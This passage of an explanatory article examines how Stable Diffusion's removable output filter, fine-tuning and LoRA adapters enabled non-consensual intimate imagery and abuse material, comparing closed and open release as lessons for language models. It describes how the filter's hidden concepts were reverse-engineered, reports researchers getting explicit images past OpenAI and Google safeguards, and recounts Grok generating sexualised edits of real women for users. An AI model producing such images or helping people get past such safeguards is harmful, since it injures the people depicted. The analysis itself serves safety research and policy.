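# Disabled safety filters and retrained open image generators, and what they taught about language models

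## Open image generators and the places where a safeguard can sit

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image model, which produces pictures from written descriptions. Researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway built it with support from Stability AI, a London start-up, and on 22 August 2022 the partners published its trained parameters for anyone to download. The download came with a safety filter and a licence, but users could switch off the filter, and nobody could check whether they kept to the licence. Some users retrained the model, and later its successors, to make sexual images that the developers had tried to block. Companies that publish language models in the same way also face the question of which safeguards still work after publication, and the image models provide several years of evidence on it.

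The two kinds of abuse that matter most in that evidence are non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which here means sexual images of real people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which here includes AI-generated material as well as photographs. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces the AI-generated share of both mainly to a small number of models whose developers trained them on web data containing pornography and then released them openly with weak safeguards. The paper also cites a rise in reports involving generative AI to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Those reports also cover grooming guides and "nudify" apps, so the figures are not a count of Stable Diffusion images.

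### How a text-to-image model works

Stable Diffusion consists of three neural networks. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the data sheet that the Munich research group CompVis published with the model, describes how they fit together.

The text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Stable Diffusion uses a ready-made encoder, CLIP, which OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors.

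The autoencoder compresses pictures and restores them. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values each, holds 786,432 numbers. Its compressed form, the latent, is a 64 by 64 grid with four values per cell, or 16,384 numbers. The heavy computation happens on this smaller grid, which is a major reason the model fits on a home graphics card.

The denoising network, of a design called U-Net, does the drawing. During training the developers take the latent of a real picture, mix in random noise ε, and feed the network the noisy latent z_t, the noise level t and the encoded caption c. The network returns an estimate of the noise, ε_θ(z_t, t, c), where θ stands for its parameters. Training adjusts θ to shrink the squared error:

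‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

To make a picture, the software starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate what to remove, and removes part of it. The developers' script repeats this 50 times by default. The autoencoder then expands the cleaned latent into pixels.

One refinement ties the picture more closely to the prompt. For the last two versions of the 1.x model that they published in August, the developers left out the caption in 10% of training examples, so the network can also estimate the noise with no caption at all. At each step the software computes both estimates and exaggerates the difference between them:

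ε_θ(z_t, t) + s · [ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, t)]

The default value of s is 7.5.

The formula for the training error is the same whatever a picture shows. If the data includes explicit pictures with explicit captions, the network gets better at generating those along with everything else.

A model's parameters θ, the numbers set by training, are usually called weights. Stable Diffusion has about 860 million in the U-Net and 123 million in the text encoder. Producing them took 150,000 hours of processor time on 256 data-centre chips. Running the model takes far less hardware. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* puts the memory needed at 6.9 gigabytes, which a gaming PC can provide, and describes the model as "a single file that compresses the visual information of humanity into a few gigabytes". Anyone who has that file can use the model without repeating the original training.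 They can also train it further on a smaller, chosen set of pictures (fine-tuning), or attach a small file of extra parameters called a LoRA adapter.

### Closed release and open release

OpenAI had previewed a comparable system, DALL·E 2, four months earlier, in April 2022. DALL·E 2 is a closed model, meaning that the weights stay on OpenAI's servers and users send prompts and get back pictures. Every request therefore passes through machines that OpenAI controls. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, the company removed the most explicit material from the training data, blocked prompts and uploaded images that its filters flagged, used automated and human monitoring, and gave people access gradually, reaching a beta release in July.

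The company could also see results and react to them. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that by 18 May users had made over 3 million images, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of those that users downloaded or shared publicly. Reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible. These figures count only what the detector caught, so they are a poor measure of the true rate of misuse. But OpenAI could identify these users and cut off their access, which nobody can do to a person running a downloaded model. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* later announced a change to how the system handled prompts describing people. The company made the change on its own servers, so every user got it at once.

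Casper, Christoffersen and Yew knew of no clearly successful attempt to get particularly offensive content past DALL·E 2's closed controls when they wrote *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, a critical essay from the months after both releases. Researchers later did get some sexual content past the safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence of anyone using DALL·E 2 at scale to make NCII of chosen individuals. Casper co-wrote both works, so their judgements are not independent, and outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's logs, but the contrast with Stable Diffusion is still large.

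An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A week after Stable Diffusion launched, Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that it differed from DALL·E because "they released the whole thing".

### Twelve days in August 2022

Stability AI gave researchers access to the weights on 10 August, before releasing them publicly. About 1,000 researchers were included, according to ActuIA, an AI news site. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* named Hugging Face, a site that stores and distributes models, as the host. More than 10,000 beta testers were already producing 1.7 million images a day through the company's own service. The licence at this stage limited the weights to research and barred recipients from passing them on without the authors' consent.

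Somebody passed them on anyway. Casper and colleagues report that the weights leaked online a few days before the planned release.

Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) found in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* that Stable Diffusion's developers had left the safety filter out of the researchers' version and added it to the code only three days before the public release. In the file history of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, the download most users would fetch, the filter's weights appear on 20 August. The public release followed on 22 August, with version 1.4 of the model and a new, permissive licence.

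Stability AI said that it had used the twelve days in between to work towards a safe and ethical release, drawing on data from its beta tests. That is a short time, and Kamachee and colleagues found no public report that the company had tested the model for sexual content or NCII. OpenAI had run its preview for about three months before the beta, and it could still tighten its controls afterwards. The developer of an open-weight model can change the version that everybody gets only before publishing it.

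### The case for releasing the weights

The developers consistently said they wanted wide access. Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, called the model the first of a series "to activate the creative potential of humanity", in a message quoted in PetaPixel's *Open Source AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Released to the Public* (2022). Stability AI (2023) argued more practically to a US House committee that open release lets developers use, integrate and adapt a model freely, and build new applications on it.

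Much of this happened. People have fine-tuned Stable Diffusion for medical imaging and for generating music, and its users soon ranged from children to professional artists. The model card's intended uses include research on bias and on the safe deployment of risky models, and Rando and colleagues' study is an example of such research. They could study how the safety filter worked because its code was public. OpenAI had described DALL·E 2's filter only in outline, so nobody outside the company could study it in the same way.

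Casper and colleagues were unpersuaded because they saw no fundamental social benefit in general-purpose image generators beyond entertainment, which they thought did not justify the harm to victims of sexual deepfakes. Their claim about benefits seems too hasty, given the research and medical uses. Their argument about timing is harder to dismiss. They granted that generators of abusive content were probably inevitable, but argued that a delay would still have given regulation and safety work time to catch up.

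### Five places for a safeguard

A developer who publishes a model's weights can put safeguards in five places. The places differ mainly in who controls the safeguard after someone else downloads the weights.

| Place | What Stable Diffusion 1.x had there | Who controls it after download |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Selection by size, looks and watermarks | Nobody can change the original training; the user can add more |
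| Weights | No safeguard listed in the model card | The user |
| Code around the model | Safety filter, invisible watermark | The user |
| Licence | A list of forbidden uses | The licensor holds the rights; the user decides whether to comply |
| Model host | Sign-up before download | The host, for copies on its own site |

**Training data.** The developers trained Stable Diffusion on subsets of LAION-5B, about five billion image-caption pairs that the German non-profit LAION gathered from the web. They began with pictures that had English captions, moved to 170 million high-resolution images, and finished on pictures that scored above 5 on an automatic rating of visual appeal and looked unlikely to carry a watermark. None of these criteria concerned sexual content. The model card warns that LAION-5B "contains adult material and is not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms",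 and researchers later also found CSAM in it.

OpenAI had instead removed violent and sexual images from DALL·E 2's training data. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explained that without this filtering, the model would learn to produce such images on request and might return them even for innocent prompts. Rando and colleagues expected such curation to prevent unsafe uses far better than any output filter. Users cannot simply turn this safeguard off, but anyone with the weights can retrain the model on the kinds of images that were removed.

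**Weights.** Developers can also train or edit the finished network to stop it producing a given subject. Once the network is published, anyone else can train or edit it too, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded, even after releasing a safer version.

**Code around the model.** A program has to load the weights and run the steps described above. The filter is part of that program. It compares each finished picture with a set of forbidden concepts and blacks out the matches. In the download, CompVis put the filter in its own folder, beside the text encoder and the U-Net. An identical filter on a provider's server would check pictures before they reached the user, but on a private machine the user runs all the code, including the filter. Stability AI accordingly described the filter as a default that removes outputs the user may not want, with settings the user can adjust.

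**Licence.** Esser replaced Stable Diffusion's research-only terms with a new type of licence in the code change *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*. According to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, such licences allow free use and redistribution but restrict how the model may be used, and the Stable Diffusion version was adapted from one written for BLOOM, an open language model. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) grants a perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence, allows commercial use and fine-tuning, and requires anyone who shares the model or an altered version to pass on the restrictions.

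Those restrictions forbid, among other things:

- breaking any applicable law;
- exploiting or harming minors;
- spreading verifiably false information, or personal information, in order to harm someone;
- defaming or harassing others;
- discriminating on legally protected characteristics;
- giving medical advice.

The licence's list of banned uses does not mention pornography or intimate images. Non-consensual intimate images would come under harassment, personal information or unlawful use, and child sexual abuse material under the ban on exploiting minors. Lawful sexual images of invented adults appear to break none of the terms, although the default filter is meant to block them.

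Enforcement is the weaker part. A licensor has to learn of a breach, identify the person and sue, but it has no record of pictures made on a private machine. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a commentary on the licence, adds that a lawsuit can recover only what the offender has, which may be little more than a promise to stop. Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms for open-weight models "effectively unenforceable". One clause reserves the licensor's right to restrict use remotely and to update the model electronically, but neither is possible when the file is on a disconnected computer. The terms do very little against an anonymous individual but have more force against a company that sells a public service, because the company has a name, an address and assets to lose.

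**Model host.** Hosts such as Hugging Face and Civitai, a site popular for altered image models, can require an account, refuse an upload or delete a model, even after the model's release. Because many users depend on a few hosts, Kamachee and colleagues regard hosts, along with developers, as the critical bottlenecks in the supply chain. But a host controls only its own site. People who already have a file keep it and can upload it elsewhere, and at least one website exists specifically to archive models and content from Civitai where Civitai's moderators can't remove them.

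## The output filter and why users could switch it off

Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in August 2022, came with an output filter, a separate classifier that checks finished images and blocks those that score as unsafe. This filter was the only safeguard in the release that could stop a particular image from reaching the user.

### How the filter judges a picture

The filter relies on CLIP, which has an image encoder as well as the text encoder that Stable Diffusion uses for prompts. CLIP gives a picture and a fitting caption similar vectors, so a program can measure how well a picture matches a phrase by comparing their vectors. Developers can therefore build a filter without collecting forbidden pictures. They write phrases for what they want to block and use CLIP to turn each phrase into a vector.

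Stable Diffusion's developers stored 17 such vectors, one for each "unsafe concept", and gave each a threshold. They added three "special care concepts", which make the filter stricter. In October 2022, Rando and colleagues described the procedure:

1. Stable Diffusion finishes a picture.
2. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into a vector v of 768 numbers.
3. The filter compares v with the three special care vectors. If any of them is similar enough, an adjustment a becomes 0.01. Otherwise a stays at 0.
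4. The filter compares v with the 17 unsafe-concept vectors, c_1 to c_17.
5. If v is too similar to even one of them, the software replaces the picture with a black one.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (‖v‖ ‖c‖)

The value is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Write t_i for the threshold of concept i. In the source code that Hugging Face publishes, the filter blocks the picture if, for at least one i:

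cos(v, c_i) − t_i + a > 0

Adding 0.01 to the score has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds by 0.01. The thresholds range from 0.18 to 0.22, so the adjustment is a quarter of the gap between the lowest and the highest.

Here is an example with invented numbers for three of the concepts. The picture shows adults on a beach.

| Concept | Similarity | Threshold | Score if a = 0 | Score if a = 0.01 |
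|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.150 | 0.18 | −0.030 | −0.020 |
| B | 0.184 | 0.19 | −0.006 | +0.004 |
| C | 0.171 | 0.21 | −0.039 | −0.029 |

With no special care match, all the scores are negative and the user sees the picture. Now suppose the picture also shows a child building a sandcastle, and the picture's similarity to one special care concept is 0.21, above the threshold of 0.20. Then a becomes 0.01. Even if the other similarities stay the same, concept B now has a positive score and the user sees a black square.

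This rule could plausibly block a harmless beach scene. According to a comment in Hugging Face's code, a larger adjustment makes the filter stronger but also blocks more benign pictures. Lowering the thresholds has the same drawback.

### What the filter covered

The developers had published the concepts as vectors, without the phrases behind them. Rando and colleagues searched for the phrases by running long lists of English words through the same text encoder and looking for matches, which took about a minute on one graphics card. They recovered 15 of the 17 unsafe concepts exactly and made close guesses for the other two. After publishing, they learned that LAION, the non-profit behind the training data, had the plain list in an obscure online repository. The list confirmed that their method had worked.

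All 17 concepts concern nudity or sex, and the three special care concepts refer to young children. None of them concerns violence or gore. Rando and colleagues found that the filter let violent pictures through, including some of children. The special care rule did not help, because it only lowers the thresholds for sexual concepts.

The list contains nothing about real people either. The filter compares pictures with phrases for nudity, so it cannot tell an invented adult from a real one, and it has no information about consent. It could reduce NCII only by blocking nudity in general. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI also filtered out prompts that contained famous people's names, according to Casper and colleagues.

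Even with sexual content, the filter made mistakes in both directions. Rando and colleagues found that it missed some sexual pictures and blocked some that weren't explicit. It blacked out eight of the 15 pictures they generated of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when they replaced him with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP places pictures of Trump close to the concept "nsfw", web shorthand for explicit material. The filter also blocked some abstract images.

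Rando and colleagues came across these cases without testing systematically, so the figures are not an overall error rate. But eight out of 15 for one man and none for anybody else is unlikely to be chance. A filter built on CLIP inherits the associations CLIP learned, and its developers may not discover them until somebody complains.

### Why the developers hid the list

The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the phrases to limit users' exposure to explicit content. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, the Hugging Face user natolambert proposed a model card note saying instead that the developers hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer.

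Neither reason explains why the developers said so little. They could have said, without printing any explicit words, that the filter covered sexual content and ignored violence. In the discussion of the note, a reader asked for "at least broad hints" about what the filter detected besides nudity. It detected only other sexual content, but nobody in the discussion said so.

This lack of information mattered most to people building products on the model. Someone making a drawing app for children could reasonably have assumed that a "safety filter" caught gore. Rando and colleagues argued that poor documentation had kept such developers from judging the risk and adding stronger blockers where needed. They also worried that somebody could repurpose a hidden list for censorship. They accepted that the model's developers had a valid reason for secrecy, which was to spare users explicit content,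 but thought the drawbacks outweighed it. They recommended that developers of future models, open or closed, document their safeguards and keep a public list of the safeguards' known failures. They based this on a basic rule of computer security, that a system's safety should not depend on keeping its design secret.

The filter had no model card of its own when they studied it. It has one now, but the description in CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* reads "More information needed".

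Hiding the list of phrases the filter checked for did nothing to stop deliberate misuse, because users who wanted the blocked pictures could run the model without the filter.

### Why the filter did not bind

Esser added the filter to Stable Diffusion's own script to check each picture after the autoencoder has expanded it from the latent and just before the program saves it. The filter either passes the picture or replaces it with a black one.

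The generator does not depend on the filter, so removing the filter changes neither the generator's weights nor the pictures it produces. Users need no training data or knowledge of machine learning to remove it.

An output filter is binding only when someone other than the user runs the program, and users run a downloaded model themselves. In a practitioner's notes on working with Stable Diffusion, Boykis (2022) described the downloaded model as having no safety filter, only warnings against misuse in the model card.

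Because the filter is separate from the model, people can also attach it to a model that came without one. Hugging Face's standard program for SDXL, a later Stability AI model, leaves the filter out. In *SDXL Safety Checker*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, developers who wanted a filter for their applications learned that they could add the old filter themselves.

The weakness became public knowledge almost immediately. Mind Matters (2022), an online magazine, told readers in August that users could disable the filter. It was commenting on a TechCrunch article from 24 August, two days after the release.

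A more accurate filter would have been just as easy to remove. Rando and colleagues suggested checking parts of a picture separately, or retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight. Either change might reduce mistakes while the filter is running, but it would not affect a user who has removed the filter. Improving the separate filters that some developers publish with open language models would likewise not affect users who have removed them.

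### Accidental exposure and deliberate misuse

Whether the filter failed depends on its purpose. Stability AI described it as a way to remove pictures that the user may not want, which would mean it was meant to protect the user. But the TechCrunch article listed it among the company's mechanisms for a responsible release, which suggests that it was also meant to protect other people from the user.

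A user could type something innocent and get pornography. Schramowski (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with short, neutral descriptions of people from different countries, and classifiers flagged about 36% of the pictures. Descriptions of Japanese people mostly produced explicit nudity, while descriptions of Americans produced ordinary pictures. The training data had the same bias. Among the training images that best matched such descriptions, 22% contained nudity on average across 50 countries, but for Japan the figure was over 90%.

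The filter was fairly well suited to protecting users from explicit pictures they did not want to see. Those users have no reason to remove it, so it hardly matters that they could. After a false alarm, they usually just have to try again. Schramowski considered the filter's false positive rate too high for measurements, but still called it suitable for warning users and keeping inappropriate pictures off the screen. Some companies that run image models for website visitors use filters for this purpose. Replicate's *Safety checking* says that the company leaves one on to protect web users, and acknowledges that it can be too restrictive. The main defect of Stable Diffusion's filter as protection for users was that it did not check for violence, and the developers had not told anyone about this gap.

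The filter did almost nothing to prevent deliberate misuse. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that Stability AI's release measures, including the filter, were not a substantial barrier to it.

Some people who make abusive images are not very determined, and even a small barrier, such as a default that blocks them, might put them off. Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) summarises a study that Google released in July 2026, which surveyed internet users in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom. Of those who admitted to making nude images with AI, 20% said they had done it for fun or as a joke, and about a third said they were experimenting with the technology. The study concluded that mandatory safeguards could deter some of this abuse.

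That argument is stronger for a phone app or a website than for Stable Diffusion in 2022. Installing the model on a home computer probably took more effort than removing the filter. Users soon didn't have to remove it themselves, because they could use a version that someone else had prepared. Within months of the release, Casper and colleagues wrote that people could use an unfiltered version interactively without knowing how to code.

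### Filters on a provider's server

Users of a closed model cannot remove its filter. To get a blocked picture, they have to find a request that the filter misses.

The AI security company White Circle got explicit pictures past the safeguards of OpenAI and Google image models in about 13% of attempts and found newer versions easier to get past, according to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, a Swiss news report from October 2026.

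A provider can repair a failure for all users at once, but only if it acts on warnings. In May 2026 the British security company Mindgard told OpenAI that it had found a way to make ChatGPT produce violent and sexualised images. Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that Mindgard received an automated reply and that a first attempt at a fix was easy to get around. OpenAI added further safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but the researchers then reported that small changes to the request still worked. OpenAI could still keep trying, and each improvement applied even to people who would never have chosen to install it.

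From late December 2025, large numbers of people on the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women without the women's consent, often to put them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted the results publicly. Reuters counted 102 attempts to put women in bikinis during ten minutes on 2 January 2026. An analysis of 24 hours on 5 and 6 January estimated that Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudified" images an hour. Users made many of these requests in plain words, so they had little to evade. Some of the images showed people who appeared to be minors.

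xAI controlled the servers throughout, and it tightened the rules in stages. On 9 January it limited Grok's image replies on X to paying subscribers, but anyone could still edit pictures through another feature on X or through Grok's own app and website. On 14 January it announced that X users would no longer be able to use Grok to put real people in revealing clothing. Verified users could still do it, and so could people using the separate app or website. In June, people were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes. Keeping the model on a server had given xAI the means to stop this, but the company used them late and incompletely.

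Grok therefore reflects badly on closed models, though many open ones had even less protection. The European non-profit AI Forensics directly asked the nine most popular image-editing models on Hugging Face to undress the person in a picture. Seven complied, according to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*. The lead researcher said that developers could choose whether to add safeguards and that many had not, so those models had no filter for users to switch off.

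Governments could put pressure on xAI. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January, and Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X announced additional safety measures. But blocking a service has no effect on a copy of Stable Diffusion already on somebody's computer. In 2022, Rando and colleagues reported the faults of Stable Diffusion's filter to the developers, who agreed that it was far from perfect. But any improved version could protect only the people who installed it and left it switched on.

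## Fine-tuning, adapters and the spread of altered models

Switching off Stable Diffusion's filter let users see everything the model drew, but it didn't teach the model anything new. The model could attempt a film star, because the web is full of captioned photographs of them, but it hadn't learned what a user's classmate looked like. Its explicit pictures also depended on the pornography in its training data. Users who wanted more had to change the model's weights, and within weeks of the release they had practical ways to do it.

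### Training a finished model further

Fine-tuning repeats the developers' training procedure on a finished model, using a smaller, chosen set of pictures and captions. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the example of someone who fine-tunes a model on photographs of cows to get better pictures of livestock.

A pretrained image generator can already draw grass, fur and daylight, so fine-tuning it takes only a tiny fraction of the 150,000 hours of processor time used to train Stable Diffusion. Fine-tuning on pornography uses the same procedure as fine-tuning on harmless images, and also benefits from the earlier training.

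Ordinary fine-tuning can change any of the roughly 860 million parameters in Stable Diffusion's U-Net. Computing an adjustment for each one takes a lot of memory. The result is a complete new copy of the model, a few gigabytes in size, so someone who wants versions for ten subjects has to store and share ten models.

### Teaching a model one particular subject

Fine-tuning on pictures of cows makes a model better at drawing cows in general, but many users wanted pictures of a particular subject, such as their own dog or a character they had invented. DreamBooth, a method published in 2022, made this personalisation practical. The user supplies a few pictures of the subject, and training ties the subject to a label that previously had no meaning for the model. The user can then put the label into any description, and the model draws that dog on a beach or in a spacesuit, although no such photograph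 exists.

The method works equally well for people. According to Kamachee and colleagues, people who misused the original Stable Diffusion for sexual images mostly made pictures of celebrities. DreamBooth and tools that redraw part of an existing photograph widened the range of possible victims to anyone with a few pictures on social media or in a school yearbook.

A developer cannot prevent this by choosing the original training data carefully, at least for the person's face, because the user supplies the missing pictures. Hawkins and colleagues also think fine-tuning works so well that developers of open models can hardly rule out deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic pictures of identifiable people.

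### Why an adapter is so small

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, greatly reduces the computing power needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. It was introduced in 2021 for large language models, and users of image models later adopted it.

Most of a network's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Take one matrix W with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning can change all d × k entries independently. LoRA instead writes the altered matrix W' as

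W' = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small, and whoever trains the adapter chooses it beforehand. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the software can add the two entry by entry. Training changes only B and A, which together contain r × (d + k) numbers.

For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 and a rank of 8, the counts are:

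- full fine-tuning: 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 numbers
- adapter: 8 × (1,024 + 1,024) = 16,384 numbers

The adapter is one sixty-fourth of the size.

This saving limits what the adapter can change. Suppose W is only 3 by 3 and the rank is 1. Let B be the column (1, 0, 2) and A the row (0.1, 0, 0.3). Then BA is

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

Six numbers determine nine changes, but every row of changes is a multiple of A. No choice of B and A could change the top left entry and the middle entry without changing any others. A rank-8 adapter can combine eight such patterns, still far fewer than full fine-tuning allows. This seems to be enough for a single face or a style of drawing, presumably because the base model can already draw faces and brushstrokes and needs only a small adjustment to produce particular ones.

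An adapter works only with a base model, normally the one it was trained on, because its matrices B and A must fit the shape of the base model's weight matrix W and were tuned to the values in W. Most adapters are therefore made for a few popular base models, and each new adapter gives users another reason to stay with its base model. People make few adapters for a base model that users reject, as many rejected Stable Diffusion 2 after its developers filtered sexual images out of the training data.

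Users can also combine adapters by adding them up:

W' = W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

The numbers s₁ and s₂ control how strongly each adapter acts. One adapter might supply a watercolour style and the other, made by a different person, a cartoon character. The resulting images sometimes have flaws because both adapters change the same weights. The sum works the same way if one adapter supplies a real woman's face and the other supplies explicit content. The person who made the face adapter may have shown only ordinary portraits with it, so a model host that checks each file separately can easily miss the abusive use.

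### How a few makers supply many users

Making an adapter takes some skill and patience, although an ordinary home computer can do the training. Using one takes much less, because the user just downloads a small file and loads it alongside the base model. The maker only has to do the work once, and copies are practically free after that.

Model hosts also made it easier to produce altered models. Kamachee and colleagues cite Civitai's report that people trained 446,000 LoRA adapters through its site in 2024, covering all kinds of subjects. Other people build altered models into websites and apps, including "nudify" services that undress a person in an uploaded photograph. Customers can use these services without knowing that a model is involved. Kamachee and colleagues also cite the network-analysis company Graphika, which counted over 24 million visitors to 34 providers of synthetic intimate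 images in September 2023. This count indicates interest in the services, but not how many images they produced or which models they ran.

Small files are also hard to remove from circulation. *Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, points out that adapters can run offline and be shared privately. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, the foundation's analysts found 202 models for making such material, some of them trained on pictures of identified victims.

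### What most adapters are for

Most people who alter image models do so for reasons unrelated to abuse, such as keeping a comic's style consistent, depicting a particular kind of building or showing a product in different settings. Hawkins and colleagues mention uses of text-to-image models in animation, architecture, education and advertising.

The researchers also provide the best available estimate of the proportions. They collected derivative models, meaning fine-tuned or adapter-equipped versions of a released model, from Hugging Face and Civitai. The base models were Stable Diffusion and Flux, an open-weight image model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. The researchers read the name and description of every derivative and recorded whether it targeted an identifiable person and whether its name advertised sexual content. The bottom row of this table is calculated from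 their counts.

| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative models examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Aimed at an identifiable person | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Advertised as sexual | 411 (4%) | 208 (5%) |
| Both | 127 (1%) | 130 (3%) |
| Neither | 9,897 (90%) | 3,009 (69%) |

The last row probably overstates harmless use, because a model with a bland name can still make explicit pictures. The researchers also left out rarely downloaded models. Even so, the large majority of Stable Diffusion derivatives had some other purpose, and discouraging all fine-tuning would mainly affect those.

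On Hugging Face, models that advertised sexual content made up 5% of Stable Diffusion derivatives but received 9% of monthly downloads. For Flux, they made up 3% of derivatives but received 13% of downloads. On Civitai, however, deepfake models made up 35% of Flux derivatives but received 21% of downloads, possibly because each one interests only people who want pictures of a particular person.

### Deepfake models on public sites

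For a wider count, Hawkins and colleagues used Civitai's "Celebrity" tag, which uploaders can apply to their models. An initial check showed that models with this tag were almost always intended to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people. The researchers collected data on all models with the tag, up to December 2024.

Researchers found 34,439 models with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022, the month Civitai opened. Four in five were LoRA adapters. Monthly uploads jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44% of the new Flux adapters on the site were made to depict a real person.

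Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded these models, so each account averaged more than 5,000 downloads. One account had uploaded 975 models, while half of the accounts had shared just one. Money does not explain much of this activity. Users could tip the makers in the site's own currency, but tips for all these models totaled roughly $1,500.

Almost all the targets were women. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two mixed groups. In the smaller sample of Stable Diffusion and Flux models, which the researchers labelled by hand, 96% of about 2,080 deepfake models targeted women. The term "celebrity" was used loosely. More than 1,000 models carried a tag for Instagram, and at least one depicted somebody with fewer than 10,000 followers on the platform. None of the Hugging Face model descriptions that the researchers examined mentioned the subject's consent.

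It is harder to tell how many of these models were used to make sexual images. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no images and relied on what uploaders wrote. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", but only 0.2% were tagged "nude". Civitai's rules forbade sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason not to state that purpose openly. Some hinted at it instead; one wrote that the model had a higher chance of producing revealing clothing. The tags are therefore probably an undercount, but counting all 34,439 models as tools for making intimate images would be equally wrong.

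The download total does not show how much the models were used, since one person may download many and never use them, or download one and make thousands of pictures. It also leaves out models that people trained at home and kept, or shared in private groups. During the study, Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells access to closed image models, but the main counts come from data that Civitai made public.

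### From celebrities to private people

People make adapters only for subjects they think are worth the effort, so famous people are more likely to have one. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan to see whom people target when they can ask for anyone. A requester there typically posts an ordinary photograph of somebody and describes the sexual image they want. Another user with the right software may reply with the result.

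The researchers collected 41 days of posts, from 27 January to 8 March 2026. They used automated classifiers to identify sexual images that were AI-generated or AI-altered, and found 15,902. They checked a random sample of 200 videos and found that more than 98% were AI-generated sexual content, so they counted all 8,203 videos. Using another classifier, they estimated that 55.8% of the images and videos combined, and 60.3% of the videos alone, showed people who were not celebrities.

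Cui and colleagues contrast the 55.8% share of private individuals with 4.7% in earlier research and describe a shift away from celebrities. That comparison exaggerates the change, because the earlier research examined MrDeepFakes, a marketplace that allowed only celebrities as subjects, and so could hardly have found many private individuals. The celebrity classifier was also right in only 88 of 100 test cases, and with that many errors the true share of private individuals could be below half.

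The requests are better evidence. Three-quarters of the 16,876 requests that the researchers identified concerned private people, a majority large enough to hold even if many requests were misclassified. Some users who fulfilled requests accepted only private people as subjects, and some wanted to know the woman's name and her relationship to the requester. Whatever the trend over time, demand for sexual images of acquaintances is clearly large, and studies of public model sites would mostly miss it. The researchers matched replies to requests by comparing faces, and found a match for about 23% of requests. This is probably an underestimate, because some faces are unclear.

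Adapters seem to matter less for private victims than for famous ones. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to estimate which model had made each fully generated image. It attributed about 42% to the Stable Diffusion family, including SDXL, and 15% to Flux. It attributed 36% of the images of celebrities to SDXL, but only 18% of those of other people. The researchers' explanation is that SDXL has many adapters for particular celebrities but none for most private people. Newer tools can edit or animate a single photograph that the user supplies, without training on that person. The researchers could not apply the detector to photographs in which only the clothes had changed.

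The study partly supports the idea that a few skilled people produce most of the content. Sixty-one named users who each shared at least five items produced 20.7% of all items, and one of them produced 780. Seventeen of the 61 also gave others technical advice. But 91% of posts on the board were anonymous, so nobody knows whether the remaining four-fifths of the items came from dozens of people or thousands.

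Users also shared links to 4,216 altered models, and uploaders described 1,451 of these as sexual. Almost all of the sexual models were on a single archive site that keeps models other hosts have removed. Of the models shared through that archive, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once but were still available.

### Which video generators people use

Open-weight video generators now raise the same problem that open image generators did in 2022. Kamachee and colleagues looked for the ones people used most for sexual content. They started with Hugging Face's general-purpose video models, left out any released before 2024, and kept those that people had downloaded over 10,000 times in the month before 8 October 2025, which gave ten model families. They counted search results for each name in ordinary and sexual AI forums on Reddit, on Civitai, and on an archive of Civitai's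 models. They had looked at more than 50 sites and groups, but most offered no way to count results.

From the counts they calculated each family's share of the ordinary results and its share of the sexual results, and divided the second by the first:

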